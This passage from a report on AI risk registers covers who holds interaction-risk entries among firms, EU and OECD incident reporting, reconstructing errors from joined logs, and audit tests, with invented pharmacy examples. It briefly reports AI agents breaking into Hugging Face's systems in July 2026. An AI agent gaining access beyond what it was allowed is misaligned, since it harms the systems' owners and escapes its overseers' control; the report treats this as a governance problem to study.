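3. The wholesaler checks those dates against its own orders. It can accept, refuse with reasons, or agree to hold the entry but decline one of the controls.
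4. If it accepts, both registers use the same reference number. The wholesaler keeps the full entry, and the pharmacy keeps a link and a list of what it must send. Neither closes its record without telling the other.
5. If the wholesaler has not accepted within 30 days, the entry goes to the health regulator with both sides' reasons. If the harm crosses industries, it goes to the body that keeps the system-level register.

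The common number also prevents double counting when a regulator combines the registers.

The deadline should depend on the harm that could happen in the meantime. At 1.8 joint failures a year, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance of at least one during a 30-day wait. A hazard that could kill someone on any day needs a deadline of a day or two.

A regulator could also refuse the entry, so escalation works only if the highest body must either accept the entry or name a provisional holder. Where no body has that duty, firms can choose an arbitrator in advance, as the bicycle maker and the tyre wholesaler did.

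### When to close an entry

A clean test record is a weak reason to close an entry when the agents keep changing. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms might assess a general-purpose agent more like an apprentice, by collecting evidence over time, although an AI cannot answer for its mistakes as an employee can.

Frequent model updates limit how much evidence can build up about each version. If the pharmacies' model changes every four months, each version has a 54% chance of being replaced before any joint failure occurs.

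Stronger evidence comes from testing something that stays the same when the agents change. For example, the wholesaler could use a fixed rule, with no model involved, to repeat last week's order for any pharmacy that sends none. To test the rule, the wholesaler could ignore all 50 pharmacies' orders in a trial run and check that the substitute orders are complete. If they are, and there is enough stock to fill them, the holder can close the entry on missing orders, with a note to reopen it if the wholesaler drops the rule or starts running it through an AI system.

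A quiet period without such a control can justify a lower rating and less frequent reviews, but the entry should stay open.

### Feeding incident reports into entries

When a report arrives, the holder should apply the sorting test, then either add the event to an existing entry or open a new one. Near misses are especially useful for tracking rare failures. If ten or more pharmacies seldom fail on the same day, for example, counting the days when five to nine fail will reveal a worsening trend sooner.

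*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers how to handle near misses, combine mandatory and voluntary channels, and learn from reports. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued before Britain's 2024 election that incident reports should help the Central AI Risk Function assess risks.

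For interaction risks, it matters whether one report can name several firms' agents.

| Channel | Who reports | Can one report name several firms' agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU report on a high-risk system | The system's provider; a deployer that finds an incident tells the provider | The definition refers to one system |
| EU report on a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | Others can appear in the chain of events, but the form asks for "the model involved" |
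| OECD common framework | Anyone with knowledge of the incident | Yes, in optional fields |
| Voluntary sharing among developers | Any developer that chooses to | Yes, if the developer knows whose agents they were |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the rule for high-risk systems, defines a serious incident as one involving "an AI system" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. That test works badly when no single system was necessary for the harm. Suppose dispatch agents from three providers send ambulances over the same bridge, any two fleets would have been enough to block it, and a patient dies as a result. Each provider could argue that the death would have happened without its agent.

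Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* for assuming one system and one occurrence. They also want confidential channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers. Their criticism is fair, though the draft does cover indirect harm. Several providers could each report the same event, and an authority would then have to match the reports. There is still time to add a common reference number, since the EU has postponed its obligations on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

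The Commission published its serious incident form for general-purpose models in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the chain of events, the root cause and any pattern of near misses among the details a provider must give. Providers must report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make firms more candid. But the reports go to authorities, so a pharmacy that depends on the model would not normally receive one. It is also unclear which incidents providers must report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

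The OECD has the most suitable reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as involving "one or more AI systems" and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. Its 29 questions include some that allow for several systems and organisations, and one on whether the incident is linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems. However, none of these is among the seven compulsory questions. The framework also leaves each country to decide how to respond. A register that adopts the form should make the interaction question compulsory and accept "owner unknown" as an answer.

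That answer would have been needed in July 2026. When Hugging Face reported that agents had broken into its systems, nobody had yet established that they were OpenAI's, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Voluntary sharing between the companies could have linked the break-in to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had already noticed what its agents were doing.

### Reconstructing an event from joined logs

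If firms combine their signed logs, an investigator can follow an error from one company to another. Reid and colleagues add that the firms need a shared way to identify each agent's owner, and recommend recording both a message and how an agent interpreted it.

Take the five agents that handle a customs declaration, and suppose the importer's form gives a weight of 12,000 kg for a shipment of 1,200 kg. All five firms label their records with the declaration's number. The investigator works backwards:

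1. The importer's log and the broker's log both show 12,000 kg, so the error came earlier.
2. The broker received 12,000 kg from the shipping line.
3. The shipping line kept no log, but the freight forwarder signed a record that it sent 1,200 kg.
4. The weight therefore changed at the shipping line or on the way to or from it, unless one of the signed records is false.

Even with a gap, the neighbours' records narrow the search to one firm and its connections. If the shipping line had logged how its agent interpreted "1200.0", the investigator might also learn that the agent had missed the decimal point.

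In the charger market there may be no mistake to find, but the holder could use the sequence of price changes to check whether price cuts met an immediate response.

Firms must also preserve the evidence. Under the European Commission's draft, providers are to inform the authorities before making changes to a system that could affect the investigation, including changes to log files. Even a routine repair can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' message board. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether logs are good enough by giving reviewers a sample of completed jobs and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct what happened.

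### Five tests for an auditor

An auditor can check most entries with a few requests. These tests are also a proposal.

| Fault | Test | Sign that the entry fails |
|---|---|---|
| No holder | Ask the named holder for the indicator's latest value | The field is blank, or the holder does not know it has the entry |
| Two holders who each rely on the other | Find the reference number in both registers and read who monitors the risk | Each register names the other party |
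| Holder without power to act | Choose an overdue control and ask how the holder can get it done | No contract, rule or legal power covers the control owner |
| Stale estimate | Recalculate it with today's agents and models | The rating changes, or a trigger event came after the last estimate |
| Entry closed because one agent passed its tests | Read the evidence for closure | The other agents could not react in any test |

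For the third test, the auditor should also ask whether the holder has enough resources. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to give people responsible for risks enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A holder outside the Code needs much the same, especially the right to access other firms' data.

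Suppose an auditor examines six entries about pharmacies' ordering agents. The entries and figures are invented.

| Entry | What the auditor finds | Recorded loss a year | Corrected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on one model fail together | The wholesaler relies on the pharmacies to monitor this, and they rely on the wholesaler | $0 | $36,000 |
| Agents order extra stock after a rumour of shortages | No holder | None given | Not yet known |
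| A wrong product code passes from clinics' agents to pharmacies' agents | The holder is a trade association that cannot see orders or change any agent | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Two agents claim the same last pack | The estimate dates from when 20% of pharmacies used agents; now 60% do | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Agents bid up the price of scarce medicines | Closed after one agent passed 500 tests alone | $0 | Not yet known |
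| Agents misread delivery dates | No fault | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $25,000 | $101,000, plus two unknown losses |

The first correction assumes 1.8 joint failures a year at $20,000 each. The fourth correction accounts for the rise from 4% to 36% in the share of encounters where both pharmacies use agents. If those agents still clash as often per encounter, the loss is nine times as high.

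The auditor had to read both registers to find the first fault, because each looks complete on its own. This fault is also the easiest to correct, since the wholesaler and the pharmacies only have to agree who will count the missing orders. The two entries without estimates should be corrected next, because either loss could be larger than all the others combined. The trade association should propose a transfer to a party that can see the orders, and remain the holder until that party accepts.
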